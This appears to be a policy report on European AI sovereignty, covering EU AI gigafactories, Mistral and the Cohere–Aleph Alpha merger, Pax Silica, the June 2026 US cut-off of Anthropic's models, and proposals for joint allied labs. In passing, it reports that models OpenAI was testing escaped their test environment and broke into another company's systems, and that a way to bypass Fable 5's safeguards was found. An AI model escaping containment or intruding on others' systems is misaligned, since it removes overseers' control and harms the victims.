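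Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only a few companies need enough compute to make such large sites profitable, and they probably include the American companies the EU wants to depend on less. EuroHPC asks bidders for a plan to bring in more European customers over time, but the first investors will care more about who can sign a large contract now. Financial feasibility counts for 40 of the 100 points in the quality assessment, while the criterion covering strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty counts for 12.

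### American chips

The chips will still mostly be American. EuroHPC gives bidders credit for letters of intent from major global suppliers and for plans to comply with export controls. It doesn't require European chips, and only encourages bidders to introduce them during the expansion if the bidders judge the chips good enough. It is firmer on software, as bidders should have European-controlled cloud and AI software running within four years of opening.

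Unlike France's partners in Eurodif, a gigafactory's host will have the machines on its own territory, and the chips will keep working if relations with Washington deteriorate. But the chips age quickly, and the expansion depends on new deliveries. A government that wanted to keep a frontier lab at such a site would need new American chips every few years.

### What the public share could train

The tender describes the sites as able to handle very large AI models. A rough calculation shows how much of the training of one such model the publicly bought computing time would cover.

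The EU can pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the equipment, and the member states would normally pay the same. Assume that this money buys 34 percent of the site's computing time. That is generous, because the price of the time must also cover buildings, electricity and staff. Assume too that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, that training uses 40 percent of this capacity, and that a run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. For the public share of a large site after expansion, the total is:

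100,000 × 0.34 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train their newest models, so the table also assumes a round figure of 10^27 operations for a current frontier run, which may be too low.

| Large site | H100 equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Share of an assumed frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share at opening | 13,600 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 4% |
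| Whole site at opening | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 12% |
| Public share after expansion | 34,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 11% |
| Whole site after expansion | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 31% |

If the real figure for a frontier run is three times higher, these percentages fall to a third of their current values. They also fall if the public buyers use only the time meant for model development. If the split at opening still applied after expansion, the public share would provide about 6 percent of the assumed run instead of 11 percent.

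The EU and the member states could get closer to the assumed training run by concentrating the computing time they buy. EuroHPC wants operators to try to give exceptionally large training jobs a single block of computing power. If the governments and the EU saved up nearly nine months of their time at an expanded site, they could in principle use the whole site for three months and reach 31 percent of the assumed run. But the operator would have to move its paying customers elsewhere, and it has promised only its best efforts. The governments would also have to agree on one model to train.

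The sites will open too late to compete with today's models. If EuroHPC signs contracts in 2027, a site may not open until late 2028 or 2029, and expanding it could take another year once funding is available. Frontier developers will probably be using much more compute by then.

### Would there be fewer entrants?

The tender's rules on eligibility, funding and sovereignty do not require governments to give up independent AI development. A government promises to buy computing time, but it does not have to close a national lab, train its models only at the shared sites or place them under common control. It can buy more time than the program requires, as long as it follows the EU's rules on state aid. The Treaty of Almelo, by contrast, restricted its members' separate commercial work on centrifuges. The gigafactories would therefore reduce the number of entrants only if governments decided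 that they no longer needed their own projects.

A government whose country does not host a gigafactory could buy computing time from a neighbour's instead of building a national site. The incentive to do so is weak, however, because most of the national money is tied to national territory. According to EuroHPC JU, a member state has to pay only if EuroHPC selects a site within its borders, and buying time elsewhere is optional. For a host, the gigafactory is itself the national site, partly funded by the EU. EuroHPC JU anticipates sites in at least seven member states (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The program may prevent some duplication, but it spreads large computing sites across Europe instead of concentrating them in one place.

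Many of the users would never have trained a frontier model. The French government says its €100 million will meet the future needs of public administrations, including research and hospitals. A hospital that runs an existing model at a gigafactory gains a European supplier, but this does not affect whether France becomes an entrant. The same is true of small companies that adapt a downloaded model, and of an American cloud company that rents half a site to serve its European clients. Such users will probably take most of the capacity, given the purchase rules and the need for large customers.

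The program could also help several national developers at once. A company that wants to train large models could rent the commercial part of a site instead of building one, and its government could add public computing time for research. With up to seven sites in different countries, more than one government might try to support a developer at home. The public time alone is too small for a frontier training run, so the subsidy is more likely to keep mid-sized developers in business than to bring one to the frontier. It could still help a developer that had private capital and lacked only a place to train.

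The program seems likely to leave the number of entrants unchanged or raise it slightly, because it lowers the cost of a national attempt without requiring restraint in return. The main limit on such an attempt would be the supply of American chips, and a developer that needed Washington's permission for each new generation would not fully count as an entrant.

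## National AI champions in France and Germany

France and Germany may each host a gigafactory, but both have also had a national champion, a domestic company that a government favours with money, contracts or protection. France has Mistral, based in Paris. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that gave up developing frontier models and agreed in September 2026 to merge with Cohere, of Toronto. A European pool meant to reduce the number of entrants would have to replace companies like these, unless they are already too far behind to count as entrants.

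### Mistral's money and its models

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round any European technology company has completed. A year earlier, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a $2 billion round that valued Mistral at $14 billion, according to *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026).

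The French state is only one of Mistral's many backers. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in the latest round, as did the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the American chipmaker Nvidia and funds that BlackRock manages. Samsung led the round, and one of the co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. Investors in the round bought at most about 14 percent of the company in total, so no government gained control through it.

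Mistral plans to spend the money on research, computing capacity for training, and expansion abroad. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it has also recently begun to earn money from computing by running models for customers in Europe, hosting other developers' models and selling regional capacity. Brookings considers this move France's most important contribution to European AI, but also a sign of the pressure on a stand-alone developer, because Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

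At the time of the funding round, Mistral's newest general-purpose models were Medium 3.5 and Small 4. In its announcement, Mistral does not claim that either matches the best American or Chinese models. It argues that organisations used to ask who could build the most powerful model, and now ask how to use AI without losing control of it. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so a bank or a ministry can run them on its own machines, sometimes entirely offline. This control is a good reason to buy a model that isn't the strongest available, and Mistral's emphasis on it suggests that the company does not expect to win customers on capability alone.

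### Aleph Alpha's retreat and the Cohere merger

By 2026 Aleph Alpha had moved from frontier models to software that helps customers build AI into their existing systems. Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue was less than €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Cohere, which sells its Command models to companies and governments, reached $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2026, but Goldman writes that it has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

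Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a partnership in April 2026. Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets and a large stake in Aleph Alpha, promised about €500 million in financing. The two companies signed the final merger agreement on 16 September, but regulators still had to approve it. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) valued the deal at $20 billion, based on earlier reports.

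The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). The Heidelberg office will focus on research, and Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer. Cohere (2026) promised to keep investing in both countries and to adopt "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty".

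Germany would need such safeguards because Canada may soon have the stronger financial claim. ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) mentions reports that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might invest another $3 billion, more than five times what Schwarz promised.

Schwarz is also building a data center in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips, enough to meet the EU's minimum for a large gigafactory after expansion. Its cloud business, StackIT, will supply Cohere with computing power. Germany could therefore have plenty of computing capacity at home but share its main model developer with Canada.

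### Rival bids for the same money

France's €100 million for a gigafactory comes on top of its own AI programs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. The sum is at most 2.5 percent of the expected cost of a site and a thirtieth of what Mistral raised in a single round. This comparison shows that the shared program is too small to draw much capital away from a national champion. It does not show how the French government ranks the two projects, because much of Mistral's money is private.

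Before the tender opened, the cloud company Scaleway was leading a French plan called AION, whose partners included the public research bodies GENCI and Inria. The group hoped to eventually install the equivalent of 288,000 H100 chips, nearly three times the EU's minimum for an expanded large site.

Germany had several plans. Deutsche Telekom discussed a site with the Canadian investor Brookfield, and Schwarz was a possible partner. The state of Bavaria prepared its own bid, Blue Swan, for a site near Schweinfurt. German bidders had to compete with one another as well as with France and the Nordic and Baltic countries.

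A larger program is also organised along national lines. Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reports that 19 EU states launched an industrial AI project in September 2026 that should direct more than €10 billion into European technology. Its legal status as an "important project of common European interest" allows each government to subsidise companies in its own country as part of a joint plan. The states can therefore share a program without agreeing on a single company or site.

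### Why governments want their own

Brookings blames national rivalry for Europe's slow progress. Member states argue over where to put computing sites, whose champion should lead, who should pay and which country should get the jobs and profits. These are ordinary political motives, since a minister who spends public money on a data center abroad has little to show voters, even if the site is cheaper and better.

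Defence gives governments a stronger reason to back a national champion. An army that wants to use AI on classified material needs a model it can run in isolation, from a supplier whose staff it can vet. It can run an open-weight model in isolation wherever the developer is based, but vetting staff is easier with a domestic company. France also treated defence separately in the 1950s, when it accepted Euratom's inspectors in its civilian nuclear plants but kept them out of its weapons programme.

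A domestic developer also helps a government negotiate. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, and the company suspended them for everyone until the controls ended. A government with its own model, even a weaker one, could have fallen back on it and bargained over access with less urgency. The Symphonie satellite project gave France and West Germany similar leverage over Intelsat before the satellites were launched.

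Prestige probably matters too. At a Paris summit in December 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans were "clearly convinced that we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. He would find it hard to say that and also tell voters that France's best-known AI company should give up its own models.

Not every government insists on a domestic AI company. Luxembourg bought a stake in a French one, a cheap way for a small state to get some influence and a share of any profit.

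### What France and Germany do together

France and Germany agree most easily on general aims and on safety. On 17 June 2026, Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* reported a joint appeal at a Paris technology fair. The following month, the two governments agreed that their AI safety institutes, France's INESIA and Germany's new DE-AISI, would work together, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. This cooperation may help both countries judge a model's risks, but it does not provide them with a model of their own.

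Relations with Washington are harder to agree on. France at first opposed the EU's joining Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, but the EU joined in late June, within two weeks of the appeal for sovereignty. Brookings takes the dispute as a sign of European fragmentation. It also suggests that governments may mean quite different things by "sovereignty", from doing without American suppliers to getting better terms from them.

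The most ambitious joint plan is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing capacity and private investment in a new research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit body with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and says the laboratory will work on frontier models and probably start in the second quarter of 2027.

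Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press report, adds that the laboratory will get 100 million hours of chip time a year and study new designs such as world models, which learn how physical environments behave. If that figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running all year. Assuming H100s at 40 percent of capacity, a year's work comes to:

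100 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

That is about 14 percent of a frontier training run of 10^27 operations, the round figure used above for the gigafactories. Newer chips would do better, but the laboratory would need much of the computing time for experiments. The laboratory therefore looks too small to compete by building larger versions of today's models. Research on new designs is a better use of the money because it can succeed without unusual amounts of computing power, as the work that produced the Transformer did.

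EFAI and the national champions can also coexist. At the same summit, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other companies made a separate promise to speed up European AI development. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year. An open laboratory might strengthen Mistral and Cohere, which could use its results and hire its researchers. Eurochemic similarly strengthened national reprocessing companies in the 1960s.

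### Are the champions entrants?

Mistral has the best claim to be a national champion in either country. It trains its own models, has just raised billions for more computing capacity, and has the backing of a government that wants independence. If a pooled allied project could persuade France to stop supporting a separate frontier effort, it might forestall the most likely new entrant in the EU.

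Mistral needs American chips, so it would not fully count as an entrant. It is also much smaller than its rivals. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Some of that infrastructure serves ordinary cloud customers, but even a tenth of the total would be twenty times Mistral's €3 billion funding round.

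France's nuclear program showed that a country can start far behind and still succeed. But building a bomb was a fixed goal, and a country that took ten years to reach it still became a nuclear power. The AI frontier keeps moving, so a developer that takes three years to match today's best model will then be about three years behind. Mistral could catch up if frontier progress slowed or someone found a much cheaper way to train models. For now, it is better described as a possible future entrant than as a current one.

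The merger of Germany's Aleph Alpha with Cohere reduced the number of companies but probably not the number of entrants. Aleph Alpha had already stopped trying to reach the frontier, for commercial reasons and without any treaty. Cohere is still trying to build competitive models and will now have more money and a large German supplier of computing power. If Cohere had a 4 percent chance of reaching the frontier alone and Aleph Alpha had none, a merger that raised Cohere's chance to 6 percent would increase the expected number of entrants. Germany has also made no promise against backing another developer, and could do so if Cohere turned out to serve Canada first.

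Mistral's funding already looks a little like a pool, with public money from France, Luxembourg and a European fund. The investors share the financial risk, but buying shares does not oblige a government to give up on building its own laboratory.

### Several companies or one laboratory

There is a good case for keeping the companies separate. They can try different methods, so one bad technical decision does not set back the whole continent, and customers who worry about dependence get a choice of supplier. A merged laboratory run by several governments might also divide its work by nationality. France and West Germany insisted on equal shares in Symphonie, which helped triple its cost.

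South Korea offers some evidence that competition can build a capable AI industry, but less evidence that it can help a country reach the frontier. The government supports several domestic consortia that compete to build foundation models. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China, and four more in the first half of 2026, according to a Korean science ministry count cited by Brookings and based on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. The Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, but the number is impressive for the money involved.

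The usual reply is that Europe cannot afford to divide its resources. Brookings argues that scattered national projects worth a few billion each are unlikely to change the strategic balance. But a rough sum, using about $1.17 to the euro and counting the possible Canadian investment as certain, shows that combining the European and Canadian projects does not change it much either.

| Money | Billions of dollars |
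|---|---|
| Mistral's September round | 3.5 |
| Schwarz's investment in Cohere | 0.6 |
| Possible Canadian investment in Cohere | 3.0 |
| EFAI's initial funding | 1.2 |
| Total | about 8 |
| Expected 2026 investment by five American companies | more than 700 |

The total is about 1 percent of the American figure, and the private part of EFAI's funding is spread over five years. Merging these projects would avoid some duplicated work, but they would reach the necessary scale only if the merger persuaded governments and investors to put in far more money. Brookings estimates that even an effort concentrated on industrial and physical AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but that existing European and national instruments could plausibly supply only tens of billions.

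A merged laboratory with that much money would also be more likely to become an entrant than Mistral or Cohere is today. Supporters of European independence would consider that a success, but anyone who wants fewer frontier developers might prefer two underfunded companies that never catch up.

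## American-led access as a substitute for allied frontier labs

A government that does not want to fund an AI developer like Mistral or Cohere can pay to use American models instead, and Washington encourages this. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aimed to "ensure our allies are building on American technology". Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that American-led systems should be "the global default". The policy mainly aims to win customers before China does, but allies content with American models also have less reason to train their own.

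### What allies can use and what they control

Most allied companies and ministries subscribe to American models or send them queries over the internet. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the American AI Exports Program is meant to add a choice of ready-made packages, led by US companies, that cover everything from chips to applications.

In a compute-for-access deal, a country offers land, electricity and quick permits for American data centers in exchange for dependable access to models. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on AI strategy for middle powers, Leicht counts OpenAI's Stargate agreements with governments as early examples. He finds most of them too limited to supply a whole economy. The Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to what he has in mind, but it has stalled.

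Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a model that is not on general sale, so they can use its strong hacking skills to find flaws in their own software. The State Department's Pax Silica agreement covers the supply chains behind AI.

| Arrangement | What the ally can use | What the ally controls |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access | commercial models, on the developer's terms | its choice of supplier |
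| Hosting data centers | models, on the terms it negotiated | land, power and permits, but not the model weights |
| Project Glasswing | one restricted model, for approved organisations | what it does with the findings |
| Pax Silica | nothing guaranteed | its own policies, with no vote on American ones |

A host has more leverage than an ordinary customer, because it could hold up permits or electricity. But without the weights, the host cannot keep a model running if the developer withdraws it.

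### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began with a handful of countries and grew quickly at a Washington summit in late June 2026, when the EU joined. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), in The National, lists Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the members. Brookings gives 24 signatories, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Canada is not a member, and France is not on The National's list. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in China's Global Times, cites a report that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

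The *Pax Silica Declaration* requires little of its signatories. They say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of AI technology, and they list frontier models among the areas for partnership. They also promise to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. The declaration creates no voting body or common budget and guarantees no supplies, and the European Commission has confirmed that it is not legally binding. NATO's nuclear planning group gave West Germany a regular seat where allies discussed American weapons, but Pax Silica offers no comparable say over how American companies train or release their models.

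In November the United States tried to widen the agreement into an economic security pact. EU governments objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. None of the signatories listed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) is an EU member. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to follow within days. It also noted that the declaration sets up five working groups but no common list of controlled technologies. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI.

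### The access cut of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which then found thousands of serious software flaws. Some were in systems that European banks and governments relied on, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access, and The Next Web describes a weeks-long standoff. At the end of May Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing.

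On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea among them. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, says that NATO also gained access and that the Europeans received Mythos 5. However, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* refers to Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out a week later. Each organisation had to meet security requirements first, so some may not have started using the model before the trouble began.

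In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model on general sale, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

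Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. A demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it immediately. It said its other models were unaffected. Taken strictly, that would have left Mythos Preview available, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe Europe as shut out of Mythos altogether. The US government lifted the order on 1 July, after 19 days.

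The order exposed a weakness in compute-for-access deals. It applied to people by nationality, so an allied government could not have kept access to the two models by hosting the servers. Advocates of these deals hope that American companies with expensive data centers abroad would lobby against a cut-off. The companies might well lobby, and perhaps shorten a cut-off, but Anthropic's prompt compliance suggests that they could not prevent one.

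### How allies responded

The G7 leaders met in France within days, but their meeting with President Trump and the AI companies did not deal with the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that security measures should not discriminate against trusted partners and that "Europe must be able to act on its own terms". Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that technological sovereignty "was never abstract". He still wanted cooperation with the United States, but from a stronger position.

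Governments then went back to negotiating. The EU and the United Arab Emirates wanted a say in the American system more than they wanted to leave it. The EU joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force. By early July it had a delegation in the United States to plan regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, though Regnier said its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An Emirati official asked Washington to include trusted partners in decisions on controls instead of imposing them.

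### The case for importing

Leicht argues that allies need the best models but cannot build them. A frontier developer needs capital, energy, chips, talent and enough revenue to pay for the next model, and he thinks every country except the United States and China is already outmatched on these. The most ambitious middle-power projects promise to match last year's American computing capacity, while the Americans keep adding more. He doubts that a new technical approach would help allies catch up, because searching for one also takes a lot of computing power and the leading labs are searching too.

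He worries more about a national lab that fails slowly than about having none. Ministers who have put a few hundred million into one may keep waiting for results, and may push hospitals and companies to use its weaker models in the meantime. He would rather see governments sign long-term framework agreements with several foreign developers, and use their strengths in the AI supply chain to get good terms. Such agreements would have to deal with three risks:

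- **Rising prices.** A country can keep its systems compatible with several models, so that it can switch.
- **Rationed supply.** Developers may need scarce chips for their own training or for customers at home. A country can spread its purchases across providers and build some computing capacity of its own.
- **A complete cut-off.** No contract rules this out. A country can run its most sensitive work in secure data centers on its own soil, and European allies could jointly keep a developer like Mistral going as a fallback.

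Buying from several suppliers works much better against the first two risks than against the third. If a ministry uses three developers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of withdrawing its service in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if all three are American and there is a 5 percent chance that Washington orders every American developer to stop serving foreigners, the chance of losing all three is at least 5 percent, and adding a fourth American supplier would not lower that minimum. The June order named only one company's models, so a second American supplier would have helped in that case.

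Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would badly damage the exporting country's credibility. The June order was a mild version, and it did little enough damage that the EU still joined Pax Silica before the order ended. The risk to credibility therefore seems a weaker deterrent than he suggests, at least against short interruptions.

### Does revocable access create entrants?

Leicht himself warns American exporters that allies may try to build their own models if the terms of access look untenable, though he expects such attempts to fail. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think the terms are already untenable. They point out that Europe depends on a private company for its strongest cyber capability, and that a foreign government can revoke that access. Access also gives Europeans no influence over how developers train and test their models, and in July, models that OpenAI was testing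 escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey therefore want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, without depending on Washington.

There is only limited evidence that the cut strengthened the wish for independence. RUSI mentions a new Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British industrial group, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Both were announced at about the time of the cut, but such projects take months to prepare, so the cut is unlikely to have caused them. Mistral's €3 billion round and the launch of the EFAI laboratory came later, but Mistral was already receiving European money well before June.

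More demand does not necessarily mean more entrants, either. RUSI expects some countries to turn to open-weight models instead, as Singapore has done by basing its national program on Alibaba's Qwen.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the atomic bomb, is a useful precedent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, had no part in its decisions and were refused access to the bomb after the war. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, while Canada had the means to build one but never did. Losing access seems to have mattered most where a government already had both the ambition and the means, which in AI points to France more than to most allies.

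### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes bringing allies into the American effort through a partnership in which the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies would train frontier models together. The allies would contribute money, energy, researchers and the supply chain positions of chip companies such as ASML and TSMC. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter program, in which three tiers of partners get different levels of technology, contracts and priority according to what they pay.

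Belfield ranks this partnership against private and purely national projects on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. Several governments would have to be told about a large training run, so no single leader could easily plan a surprise move in secret. Rivals would therefore have less to fear. The participants' combined lead in chips and talent would also leave more time for testing. The rankings are Belfield's judgments, and two of his criteria, avoiding a race and peacefulness, both depend largely on how rivals react, so counting them separately makes the partnership's advantage look bigger.

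The United States would probably make the final decisions. The allies could object or leave, but Belfield does not expect them to get a vote, because voting could lead to deadlock or to the United States being outvoted. The computing clusters would be in the United States under American security. Members could use the models remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights and run them under monitoring.

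The Multilateral Force would have given West Germany more formal power than this, because it offered its members a vote. An ally's threat to leave would also be weak, because it could take home its researchers and stop paying, but the newest chips would stay in America. Its best leverage would come from outside the project, through supplies the project needed to keep growing.

Under Belfield's proposal, once the partnership was working well, chipmakers would sell it their most advanced chips first, perhaps exclusively for a time. Rival labs could still operate, but with older chips, so a lab in Paris would be a generation behind. This would probably reduce the number of entrants more than any access deal, and it would apply to American companies as well as allied ones. It would also concentrate power, as Belfield acknowledges, perhaps leaving one frontier project where there had been about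 four.

### Do current arrangements require a renunciation?

No current arrangement is known to require an ally to give up a frontier lab. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no promise to do so, and Project Glasswing's published conditions concern security. An ally can buy American models and host American data centers while financing a competitor, much as France belonged to Intelsat while it built Symphonie.

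The closest thing to a demand for renunciation is a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on 14 August 2026. According to Brookings, it was addressed to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June. It calls Pax Silica incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined despite also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project among middle powers. Even on that reading, it would restrict membership of international bodies but not purely national labs. Reuters could not establish whether the department sent the letter.

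Washington can also discourage an allied lab without asking for a promise. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the rules on cloud contracts or bring up security ties. The United States used its control of rocket launches against Intelsat's rivals in much the same way.

So far, the signatories of Pax Silica have not acted as if joining meant giving anything up. Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and the EU had all joined by the end of June, and in December all four helped launch EFAI.

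## Proposals for a joint frontier lab without the United States

EFAI will start with just over €1 billion, too little to match American developers by building larger models. Several groups of researchers have proposed other joint labs that the United States would not lead. Their plans range from a ten-person team to a $500 billion program, and the researchers disagree about whether a lab would still be worth having if it never reached the frontier.

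### Four designs

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by 29 researchers in November 2025, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with skilled people and some computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It names no founding members. The members would pool compute, researchers and data, and share the cost of having experts clean and label the data. The partnership could begin on rented machines but should then move to its own, because a foreign owner could cut off access. It would run many small experiments and a few large training runs at a handful of core sites.

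The plan relies on better methods to make up for lower spending, so it needs excellent researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who moved to California long ago and might have a reason to return, but it doesn't measure how many would.

The proposal in *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is modelled on the European aircraft maker. Ten named countries, including Canada, Japan, France and Germany, would each choose a national lab or company to join a shared "Public AI Company". The company would do the expensive early training once for all of them, and the national branches would adapt the models to local languages and run them. An op-ed in the Dhaka Courier describes the result as a family of open-source base models. Tan and colleagues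 want to start with two to four labs. They think ten people with 100,000 hours of chip time, worth about $150,000, could build a first product in three months from existing open models. That much chip time is enough for a demonstration but not for a new frontier model, and is a thousandth of the yearly amount that Le Fil IA reported for EFAI.

Project Tapestry is a network of institutions. It isn't strictly a project without Americans, since its host, the AI Alliance, is a non-profit whose chairman works at IBM. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a meeting of about 30 people in Paris in May. A central team would train a base model. Participants would train copies of it on their own data and send back the changes to the weights, but not the data. Reviewers would decide which changes to merge. A participant that left would keep its copy, which is meant to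 stop anyone from taking the technology away later. In June, India's BharatGen agreed to help lead the work on distributed training, according to the AI Alliance.

Anton Leicht, a sceptic who had argued that middle powers should import their models, set out the most expensive design in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026). He wrote the essay days after the American access cut of June 2026, and says readers can take it as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work. The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. A small group of founders would run it like a private company, while governments would pay most of the cost and own the result.

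| Design | Members | Scale | Existing labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | unnamed bridge powers | a leading cluster costs about $21 billion by 2028 | build on the shared models |
| Tan and colleagues | ten named countries and others | about $150,000 of computing at first | become national branches |
| AI Alliance | institutes and companies | still arranging funds in May 2026 | keep their own versions |
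| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia at first | about $500 billion over four years | the project buys about half the sector |

### Checking the $500 billion

Leicht warns that his figures may be well off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. The items add up to roughly his total.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips and their data centers | 275–300 |
| Protection against political backlash | 80 |
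| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing firms | 25 |
| Renting compute before the sites open | 25 |
| Electricity, grid and power plants | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The chips are Nvidia Blackwells, the generation after the H100. The budget allows $92,000–100,000 for each one, including its share of the building. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would cost €4–5 billion. If one Blackwell does the work of about 2.5 H100s, that is roughly $117,000–146,000 per Blackwell, including the building. Leicht's price therefore looks a little low for Europe, though a buyer of 3 million chips might get a discount.

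His power estimate also looks low. He allows 5–6 gigawatts, or at most 2 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts about 3.7 million chips of a similar type on 10 gigawatts, or 2.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, Leicht's lab would need about 8 gigawatts. He also sets aside only $3 billion for electricity. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, that would pay for about a year of running 5.5 gigawatts:

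5,500 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $2.9 billion

The $25 billion budget for buying firms is out of date. Investors have since valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, which would take up almost all of it, and the Cohere merger is worth another $20 billion. Leicht sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but the salaries he suggests would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the chips.

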